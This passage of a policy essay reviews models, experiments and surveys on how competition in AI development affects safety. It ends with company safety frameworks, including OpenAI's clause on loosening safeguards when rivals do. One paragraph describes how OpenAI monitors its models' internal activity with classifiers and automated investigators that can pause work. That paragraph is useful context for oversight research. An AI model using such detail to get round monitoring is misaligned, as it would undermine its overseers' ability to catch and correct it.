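| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
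|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

Small cuts can take the teams to these levels. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, suppose both teams begin with complete safety. The leader would win, for a payoff of 1, and the follower would get 0.5. But the follower can get almost 0.8 by cutting its safety to just under 0.8 and winning. The leader responds by cutting its own safety slightly, the follower cuts again, and they stop only when the leader's safety is down to 0.4 and the follower's to 0.2. The leader still wins, but its payoff is now 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2. This race to the bottom leaves both teams worse off, even though neither was reckless or ignorant and each cut made sense given what the other had done.

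The formula supports the case for both a longer American lead and better relations with Beijing, because a larger lead permits more safety and greater hostility permits less. Only the ratio of the two matters, so halving the hostility has the same effect on safety as doubling the lead, and a policy that doubled both would leave the danger unchanged. Jeffrey Ding's warning that tighter chip controls would damage cooperation with China therefore concerns safety as well as diplomacy, though the model doesn't show how much hostility a given control creates.

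Armstrong and colleagues did not consider enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory.

The leader in this model always uses its lead for safety, because it knows the risk and would lose everything in a disaster. A government that thought the danger was a hoax would have no reason to do this. The model also measures the lead in units of capability, and nobody knows how to convert these into months, the unit Epoch AI uses. A six-month lead might be 0.05 or 0.5 in the model.

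### When safety rules help

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when a government should intervene. They simulated a population of teams that race in pairs over many rounds and tend to copy whichever strategy has been most successful. Unsafe teams work faster, but each risks a setback that wipes out its winnings.

In a short race for a large prize, unsafe teams might work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but face a 60% risk of a setback. Two safe teams can each expect half the prize, counted here as 1 point. Two unsafe teams also share the prize and get it sooner, but each keeps its share only 40% of the time, so each expects 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 points. An unsafe team that races a safe one takes the whole prize, worth an expected 2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 points. Each team is therefore tempted to be unsafe, but if both are, each expects 0.6 points instead of 1.

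The result changes with the risk. At this speed, there are three ranges:

| Risk of a setback | What teams do | What would pay them best | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Race unsafely | Racing unsafely | Delays the benefits |
| 33% to 78% | Race unsafely | Working safely | Makes teams better off |
| Above 78% | Work safely | Working safely | None |

The lower boundary is 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of unsafe teams, and the upper is 1 − 1/(3s). Both rise with s, so the more time a team saves by skipping precautions, the greater the danger must be before it stops skipping them.

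The length of the race matters too. When victory is far off, teams' payoffs come mainly from what they earn along the way, and most teams work safely without any rule requiring it. Han and colleagues found that in such a race a government might do better to encourage some risk-taking if disasters are unlikely. A long race also gives teams time to react to each other. Starting safely and then copying the opponent's last move works well in a long race but makes little difference in a short one. A later paper, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), reports an experiment in which people played a similar game.

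The top row of that table, which an opponent of regulation could cite, rests on a narrow definition of welfare, because Han and colleagues count only the average payoff of the racers. Even in the version where the racers share the damage, nobody outside the race is harmed. That assumption fits a start-up risking its investors' money. But if a failure could kill people who never entered the race, a 30% risk would be intolerable, and rules would be worth having at much lower levels of risk.

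### More companies in the race

American companies also race each other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes their AI less likely to cause catastrophe. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

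Once there are more than a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. If a rival's AI causes a catastrophe, a company suffers whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. This could explain why the head of an AI company can sincerely warn about extinction and still order more chips, and why he might want a law that slows everyone down, including him. A company in this kind of race would have a reason to ask for rules even if they gave it no advantage over smaller competitors, so Amodei could have asked for them without seeking the regulatory capture that David Sacks accused him of.

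More resources always speed up the race in this model, but their effect on safety depends on the same threshold. Extra computing power can make each company safer when there are few of them, because they put some of it into safety, but it makes them more dangerous when there are many. Limiting everyone's compute could therefore make a small industry less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that governments could combine limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, or fund a cautious public project.

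A merger that makes catastrophe less likely would also leave fewer companies, each with more power. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher, fears that outcome. Catastrophe is the only danger in this model, so it can't be used to compare the two dangers.

### When the danger is shared

The risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every competitor gives them all a reason to be careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when that reason is strong enough to make profit-seeking companies slow down without a government order.

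In the model, two companies each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Safety research advances at a constant speed, g, which is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable AI is no further along than safety research. Once it gets ahead, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. The further ahead it is, the higher the risk can be.

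Suppose that a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research advances at half of full speed. What the companies do then depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens companies that race:

- Below a hazard of 0.5, calculated as (1 − g) × (2 − 1), they can't sustain pacing. Either company would gain by racing.
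- Above 1, calculated as (1 − g) × 2, constant racing by both breaks down. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing can last. If each company expects the other to race, both race. If each expects the other to pace, both pace, and both earn more.

If safety research speeds up to 0.9 of full speed, the two boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Pacing then becomes possible at much lower levels of danger, because companies give up less by waiting for safety research.

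In the middle range, the problem is trust. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had raced, but that is enough to keep it racing. If the leader believed its rival would slow down too, it could decide to slow down, even with the same technology. Amodei's call for coordination makes sense in that situation. Sacks's reply that worried companies are free to slow down on their own applies only in the highest range.

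Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If they do, pacing AI may conflict with staying ahead. In the model's pacing outcome, the leader slows down while the follower races to catch up, and then they advance side by side. Amodei treats the lead as time that can be used for caution, but in this model a leader facing enough danger values safety more than its lead, so it gives up the whole lead and keeps pacing. A real government would also have to consider what an equal rival might do with its armed forces.

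Waiting too long to slow down can also rule it out. If capability is already far ahead of safety research, the leader keeps racing, because safety research would take too long to catch up and the existing models would stay dangerous in the meantime.

The model is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that companies lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find pacing easier to sustain. But the model also assumes that both companies know how dangerous the technology is. Real companies disagree about that, and an executive who believes the danger is low will race even if it is high.

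### Three laboratories and a prize

None of these models gives a length of time or a chance of catastrophe that a policymaker could compare with a real proposal. Gan (2026) tries to supply both in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used Anthropic's Claude for some of the algebra and code, and reports checking all of its output.

The model covers a "takeoff period". It begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three American laboratories go through it, and the model works as follows:

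1. Each laboratory divides its compute. At full speed, 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months.
2. Capability research speeds up as AI improves, and is ten times as productive at the end as at the beginning. At full speed the period takes 18 months, and the second half of the progress happens in about the last three.
3. Safety research builds up knowledge that protects every later model. A year of it at the 5% share cuts all later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. More compute helps, but with diminishing returns, so a laboratory that quadruples its safety share learns only 1.5 times as fast.
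4. The hazard comes half from having powerful AI in use and half from training something more powerful. Over 18 months at full speed, the chance of catastrophe adds up to 75%, and a catastrophe at one laboratory destroys the value of all three.
5. One laboratory wins a commercial prize, worth half the industry's value at the end. An earlier finish improves its odds. A laboratory that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

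In Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the danger in a full-speed takeoff is concentrated at the end. The monthly hazard rate rises from 0.0047 to 1.20, and a month at the final rate would carry about a 70% chance of catastrophe.

Slowing down lets safety knowledge accumulate before the most dangerous stage, so delay is usually worthwhile for the industry as a whole. Each of the three laboratories has less reason to delay. If one finishes a month later, the whole industry becomes safer, but that laboratory's own work accounts for only a third of the hazard, and it ignores the benefit to its two rivals. It also gets its profits a month later and becomes less likely to win the prize.

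Gan expresses the result as the reduction in cumulative hazard that would justify a month's delay. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule for all three laboratories, a reduction of 0.0025 would justify the delay, just offsetting the cost of receiving the profits later. A racing laboratory ignores two thirds of the benefit, so it needs a reduction three times as large, 0.0075. The risk of losing the prize adds another 0.075, bringing the total to about 0.083, or 33 times the reduction needed under the common rule.

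| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four laboratories race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three laboratories, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
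| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Gan also tested a rule that every laboratory must put 25% of its compute into safety research. If laboratories may still choose their own speed, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%, because they respond to the lower risk by racing harder and put all their remaining compute into capability research. If they must also follow a common rule on speed, the chance falls to 4.1%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord's audits, like the safety requirement alone, could lower the risk without slowing the race.

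One laboratory can't reduce the risk much alone. If only one of the three adopts the common rule's tiny research share, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a company that convincingly commits to caution, because they expect its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize, and they would speed up if the prize were smaller.

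### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan's main inputs are judgements rather than measurements, and come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They include the 18 months, the 75%, the three companies, and the estimate that strict safety rules would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40%, which Gan used to calculate how productive safety research is. Gan calls the result an illustrative scenario. The model also assumes, rather than predicts, the racing speed in the table. Gan set companies' spending on capability research at half their compute, then worked out how much a head start must improve a company's odds of the prize to make them spend that much.

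For some inputs, no answer exists. The fit fails in four cases:

- The full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months.
- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%.
- Strict safety rules would leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49%.
- More than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful AI in use, as opposed to training something more powerful.

The first two cases are plausible. Gan cites median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for the length of this period, and some of these are too short for the model to fit. Surveys of AI researchers put the median chance of a catastrophe at 5 to 10%, which is also too low for the model to fit. Gan answers that those surveys don't ask about a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous than the average future. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the right number is 25% or 75%.

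Competition can still matter when the fit fails. If Gan assumes a 9-month takeoff, keeps the same contest for the prize and lets the companies choose their own speed, they spend 95% of their compute on capability research. The chance of catastrophe is then 77%, compared with 9.8% under a common rule. A common rule still lowers the risk when the inputs change, but the size of the reduction depends on them. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case.

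The common rule also looks less practical on inspection. It nearly bans capability research, leaving it about 1/1,700 of the industry's compute. The takeoff would last even longer if compute did not keep doubling every six months, which would multiply it about 2,900 times over 69 months. The version that limits the delay to 12 months is easier to imagine but still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

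Gan leaves foreign competitors out of this model and treats restraint between countries in a separate one. The common rule adds 51 months, many times the current American lead, but the model doesn't cover what China would do in that time. Each laboratory also chooses a single research share for the whole period and can't respond when a rival slows down or cheats.

Other modellers admit similar gaps. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the speed of safety progress as fixed, although companies and governments decide how much to spend on safety. Han and colleagues leave out the possibility that accidents would make people distrust AI and delay the whole race. RAND, the American research organisation, says its own racing model does not capture the full complexity of the present competition.

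These models are good for checking which way an incentive pushes. If a company stands to gain a great deal by being first and others bear part of the risk, it will go faster and take less care than the whole group would want. Several quite different sets of assumptions lead to that conclusion, so it probably doesn't depend on any one of them. No model can show how strong the effect is in a real company, which also has customers, regulators, lawyers and employees who might quit. Learning that requires studying how people and companies behave.

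### Competitors, openness and information

Most modellers agree that additional competitors make a race more dangerous. Han and colleagues found that with more teams, there is a wider range of risks in which teams race against their own interest, since a larger group is more likely to include at least one reckless team. In one version of Gan's model, each laboratory slows down when there are more of them, but the total danger still rises because of their number. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the opposite result when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for much more than risk-taking. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

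The models differ more on openness. Gan finds that laboratories that published every discovery immediately would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. They would have no reason to hurry, because none could get ahead. Each would also bear the full danger of its own discoveries, because its rivals would use them immediately. Companies that publish a model's parameters months after finishing it, and keep some of their research private, are much less open than this.

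Complete publication would also give American discoveries to Chinese companies, an effect Gan leaves out of the calculation. An American government might then have to choose between a calmer race at home and a lead over China. Gan's model also covers only AI that escapes its makers' control, not criminals who strip the safeguards from a published AI system.

The sharpest disagreement is about what competitors should know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5 and the teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4:

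| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 60% | 84% |
| Its own capability | 82% | 89% |
| Everyone's capability | 73% | 87% |

A team that learns it is weak, or only just ahead, cuts back on safety to compensate, an adjustment it couldn't make without that information.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude nearly the opposite, that secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose companies keep new models hidden for six weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and safety research advances at half of full speed. A company that secretly broke an agreement to pace would be three weeks of full-speed work ahead before its rival noticed. The longer models stay hidden, the more a company gains by breaking the agreement. Independent evaluators inside each company could reduce that gain by revealing progress earlier. But when the danger is low enough, companies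 race however much they know about each other.

The two results differ because the competitors can do different things with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep watching each other and can punish a cheat by racing. Today's companies release new models every few months and have time to respond to each other, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions. In a final sprint too short for anyone to respond, Armstrong and colleagues' warning would matter more.

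The subject of the information also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of competing countries, suggests that a confident leader may be more willing to race if everyone knows how much capability superintelligence requires, because it can then be sure of winning. RAND's researchers expect countries to keep accelerating until shared knowledge of the dangers lets them coordinate. A government could act on both findings by sharing its safety test results with its rival, but not its estimate of how close superintelligence is.

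## What experiments and surveys show

Formal models assume that competitors respond to incentives in particular ways. Researchers can test part of that assumption by paying people to race each other. They can also ask experts how dangerous competition is and voters whether they would give up some of the lead for safer AI.

### A race for two pounds

The most direct test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026 by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. Han was also the lead author of the 2019 model of when safety rules help. Strangers were paired online, and each played a company racing for "technological supremacy". The instructions didn't mention AI.

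In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Each round, players earned 4p each if both chose Unsafe and 2p each if both chose Safe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned almost 5p and the Safe player about 1p. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won £2, and players who tied split it.

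Winners could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% chance of losing those earnings. The same risk applied to players who tied, but not to losers.

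Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 of them finished. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 players, starting from the second round.

### The predictions that failed

The researchers registered their hypotheses in May 2024, before collecting any data, so that they couldn't choose a test afterwards to suit the results. The data didn't support their prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The data also didn't support their prediction that a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, would influence how often that player chose Unsafe.

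| Maximum risk | When the group played | Players | From South Africa | Unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | June to July 2024 | 105 | 23% | 56% |
| 90% | August to October 2024 | 136 | 43% | 56% |
| 10% | From November 2024 | 97 | 69% | 64% |

The rules may partly explain why the 60% and 90% groups behaved alike. Against a rival who always played Safe, one Unsafe move was enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race, that move carried a setback risk of about 7% in the 60% group and 10% in the 90% group. Either was a small risk to take for winning the whole £2 instead of splitting it.

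Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe more often, and the difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison. But this group played later than the others and came from a different mix of countries, so the lower risk may not be the only cause. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the differences between the groups are no longer significant.

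### Copying a rival and falling behind

After the planned tests failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy each other. In the main regression, when a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 1.9 (a coefficient of 0.640). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

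The effect is smaller in the regression the researchers planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. The coefficient in that regression is 0.282, meaning the odds are about 1.3 times as high, with a p-value of 0.057. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from risky players happening to be paired with each other.

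The evidence on falling behind is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players tended to choose Unsafe less often the further ahead they were. The p-value was 0.048 when the regression included the player's first move and 0.113 when it didn't. Players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. In a simpler regression that averages over these situations, leaders also played a little less safely, though that result isn't significant either.

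The paper's title says that falling behind *drives* unsafe development, which is more than the study shows. One of several specifications gives a significant result, but it applies only after both players have been safe, and the researchers found it after their planned tests had failed. They also warn against reading the regressions as causal. A more accurate title would be "Players tend to match a rival's unsafe moves".

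Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population with four types of player. Two types never change their move, and the other two start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy their rival. The simulation roughly reproduces the differences between the groups. But the researchers chose the four types after seeing how people had played, so the fit doesn't independently confirm their explanation.

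### From players to laboratories

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself made people less careful. Testing this would require another group playing the same game alone.

Participants also had little at stake. They received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of at most £5. Someone who risks losing £2 may enjoy the gamble, but a company director who risks a lawsuit has lawyers and must answer to a board. Firms and governments also make decisions in groups, over years, and under regulatory scrutiny.

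The biggest difference between the game and the AI race is that a setback in the game harmed only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI disaster could harm everyone. The experiment can't show whether endangering other people too would have made players more careful, out of concern for them, or less careful, because someone else would bear part of the harm.

Earlier experiments give better support for the idea that people who trail take more risks. Economists have studied contests in the laboratory since at least the 1980s, mostly without reference to AI. Fernández Domingos and Han reviewed this work and concluded that people often gamble more when they have little chance of winning, or when the winner takes most of the prize. Someone who will probably lose anyway gives up little by gambling. The size of the effect depends on the rules of the contest and on whether people have won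 or lost before.

Losers in the 2024 game never suffered a setback, so a player who was far behind could choose Unsafe at almost no risk. That should have made any effect of falling behind easy to see, so it is surprising that there was so little clear effect.

The experiment provides very little support for the argument that a large American lead would leave room for caution. The evidence of copying is somewhat stronger, and it fits Abiri's account of mutual deregulation. It also suggests that careful behaviour might spread if each side could see the other being careful, but Fernández Domingos and Han didn't test this.

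### What experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 dangers from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read each other's anonymous reasons, and may then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

One of the dangers was "competitive dynamics", defined as AI developers or "state-like actors" racing for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, which put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competition by 2030 at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as they were, and at 7% if they took practical, cost-effective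 precautions. This was one of the largest drops for any danger. The experts may think that racing is easier to fix than most problems, although a higher starting estimate also leaves more room for a drop.

"Catastrophe" is used broadly here to include either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Nvidia lost almost six times that much market value in one day in January 2025.

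The definition also assumes that racing makes AI less safe, so the experts estimated how bad the result would be without being asked whether the assumption was true. Their answer doesn't separate America's race with China from OpenAI's race with Anthropic.

The experts may be more worried than their colleagues, since some volunteered and each rated only dangers in their own field. Many are also listed as authors, and the author list includes Han and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the critic of race rhetoric. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list of dangers, competitive dynamics didn't make the top five. The 16.6% is best treated as a sign that specialists take the problem seriously.

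### What voters say when safety has a price

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, though many don't feel strongly about it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, in which 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing AI. Another 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54% chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. People over 64 were more than twice as likely to do so as people under 30. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports stronger support for U.S. leadership.

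Many respondents were also wrong about who is ahead. American models lead on almost every test, but only 12% told Pew Research Center that the United States was more advanced, while 36% said China was and a third weren't sure. Chatbot users were as likely as everyone else to say China was ahead. A politician who warns that America must catch up is therefore speaking to many people who already think it is behind.

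Neither survey mentioned what the country might have to give up to lead. In April 2026 the polling company Change Research asked American voters about that trade-off. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead as a result. Republicans were less keen than Democrats and independents, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. In March 2025 the company had asked 2,299 registered voters a similar question, and most preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive.

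These answers are compatible with Pew's, since a voter can think leadership is very important and still think safety matters more. But a forced choice gives no option to people who believe the country can have both, and it rests on the disputed premise that rules would make America lose its lead.

Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a March poll with a similar result. The poll is weaker evidence because a coalition of artists' organisations that campaigns on AI and copyright paid for it. It also compares the popularity of two aims that people can support at the same time.

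*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, measured preferences for AI rules indirectly. Respondents evaluated invented sets of rules with several features that varied at random, so the researchers could work out how much each feature mattered. People in all seven countries preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. On average, they also preferred international rules to national ones.

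The evidence from Britain and China is less direct. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each country in January 2026 for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), but it asked about military AI, and someone who wants speed with weapons might still want caution with chatbots. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published a survey of Chinese students. They leaned towards thinking that AI won't be safe unless China and the United States cooperate, though about a quarter thought it would be safe whether or not they did. They also rated AI with the wrong goals the least likely of the listed causes of human extinction, below pandemics and nuclear war. The students' answers are weak evidence of what the Chinese public thinks, and even weaker evidence of what the government thinks.

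### When the question mentions China

Most voters chose stricter rules in both Change Research polls, but the polls don't reliably show how much difference naming China makes, because they were a year apart and differed in other ways. To test this properly, researchers would ask similar people the same question at the same time, mentioning China in only half the copies.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report, describes a closely related experiment. Everyone in the experiment read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race would cause a catastrophic war. The third quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on the same risk and on using AI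 for the good of everyone.

The article about staying ahead barely changed anyone's views. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, a 27% drop in agreement that America should invest more in military AI. It didn't clearly increase support for cooperation, and Hawking's similar warning had no clear effect on either question. One clear effect out of six could be luck, or Musk may have been more persuasive than Hawking.

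Most people also saw less conflict between the two policies than the researchers did. On average, respondents weakly agreed both that America should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

Everyone in the experiment had read about China, so it can't show the effect of mentioning China. Many Americans had also heard such warnings for years. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home*, a study of CNN and Fox News transcripts from 2010 to 2020, found that both channels increasingly portrayed China as a threat.

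Outside AI, messages about China have had clearer effects. In *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, Yeung and Xu showed Americans real warnings about Chinese threats to security. Support for an assertive foreign policy rose among both Democrats and Republicans, whichever party the warning came from. This doesn't show whether the same people would accept weaker safety rules for AI.

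### Whether insults make cooperation harder

Politicians who describe a rival as evil may later need its help. The best experiment on what happens then is *The cost of dehumanization* (Ghosn and Bayram, 2025), which surveyed 1,000 Americans in October and November 2018 about working with Iran against the terrorist group ISIS.

Participants read about an invented senator, John Ramsey, who had opposed cooperation with Iran but changed his mind after a briefing by military and intelligence chiefs. In one version, he had said only that the United States should not cooperate with Iran under any circumstances. In the other, he had called its government a "messianic apocalyptic cult" and compared an agreement with it to one with the devil. Ramsey was a Republican in half the copies and a Democrat in the rest. Participants then rated, from 1 to 4, their support for cooperating with Iran against ISIS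 in Syria.

When Ramsey was a Republican, the insults lowered average support from 2.85 to 2.45. Ghosn and Bayram estimate that the insults also cut the share of people who strongly supported cooperation from 20% to 9%, and raised the share who strongly opposed it from 7% to 16%. When Ramsey was a Democrat, the insults had a smaller effect relative to the milder Democratic version, only about a third as large in their main regression.

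The study is relevant to AI because Iran and the United States had a common enemy in ISIS, much as China and the United States would if AI escaped human control. But ISIS was already killing people, while voters would have to take the danger from advanced AI partly on trust. The insults also included the claim that Iran was determined to destroy the region. Some participants may have turned against cooperation because they believed this, which would have been reasonable if the claim were true.

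In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the freelance policy adviser Falcucci used research of this kind to criticise Amodei's essay on pacing. Falcucci objected to words such as "authoritarian" and "grave danger", and thought the two countries would do better to start from the dangers they share. Those words are much milder than "cult" and "devil", and the experiment can't show whether they would do similar harm. Even in the experiment's gentler version, the senator began by refusing to work with Iran at all, so Ghosn and Bayram never measured how people respond when a politician only calls a rival dangerous.

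## What companies have done to safety work under competition

AI companies have billions of dollars at stake, compared with a few pounds for the people in those experiments. Several companies have published rules about when they would delay a model or stop training one. The companies' record since 2023, including the times they rewrote those rules or slowed down, is the most direct evidence of how competition affects safety.

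### Safety's share of the budget

No leading laboratory seems to publish audited figures for the share of its money, staff and compute that goes to safety. Such figures could settle much of the argument over whether competition weakens safety work, because if the share fell whenever a rival got closer, competition would be the obvious explanation. But the figures would depend heavily on definitions. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count the work as safety or as product development. Published safety papers are easier to count, but a company in a hurry might keep doing safety research and stop publishing it.

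In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. Less than a year later, in May 2024, both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Outsiders don't know how much of the promised compute the team received.

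In August 2026 OpenAI gave another figure of 20%, which measures something else. It had begun to monitor its most capable models much more closely while they trained and worked. Programs called classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token it produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look at what the model did and at whatever reasoning they can see. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company estimates that all this adds about 20% to the inference compute it monitors. (Inference means running a model to produce output.)

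Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called the 20% monitoring overhead "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine", which overstates its share of total compute. If a company used 60% of its compute for inference and monitored a quarter of that, the monitoring would take 3% of its compute. The 20% is also OpenAI's own estimate, varies by workload, and excludes safety research and testing. It is a useful measure of the compute needed for one precaution, but it doesn't show whether safety's share of the budget has gone up or down.

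### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Companies' safety frameworks are easier to compare over time because old versions stay public. OpenAI rewrote its own in April 2025. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI promises not to release one without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

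The framework has a section on what happens if another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only if:

- it judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to back this up.

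OpenAI was blunter in its announcement, where it wrote "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line.

The clause is stricter than a brief summary suggests, because a company that uses it must stay safer than its rival. Two companies with the same clause therefore could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other forever. But if a rival had almost no safeguards, this condition would allow a company to have very few. The condition about overall risk is also easiest to meet when the risk is already high. If one company's model can help anybody attack a power grid, a second such model adds less risk than the first did, and a third adds less still. Each company could honestly conclude that its own release made little difference. OpenAI's leaders would also judge for themselves whether they had met the conditions.

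OpenAI made other changes in the same revision without mentioning rivals. It stopped using the framework to track how persuasive its models are, leaving persuasion to its usage rules, and gave less priority to safety drills. It also created a separate category for AI that speeds up AI research. A company can loosen or tighten its rules for reasons unrelated to competition, so the wording of a framework is better evidence of competitive pressure than its timing.

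According to The Decoder, press reports from about the same time said that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Under the framework, OpenAI planned to rely on automated tests because it was releasing models more often, and to save slower expert investigations for cases that needed them. This is a partly innocent explanation for the shorter reviews, since better tools could make them as good as the longer ones.

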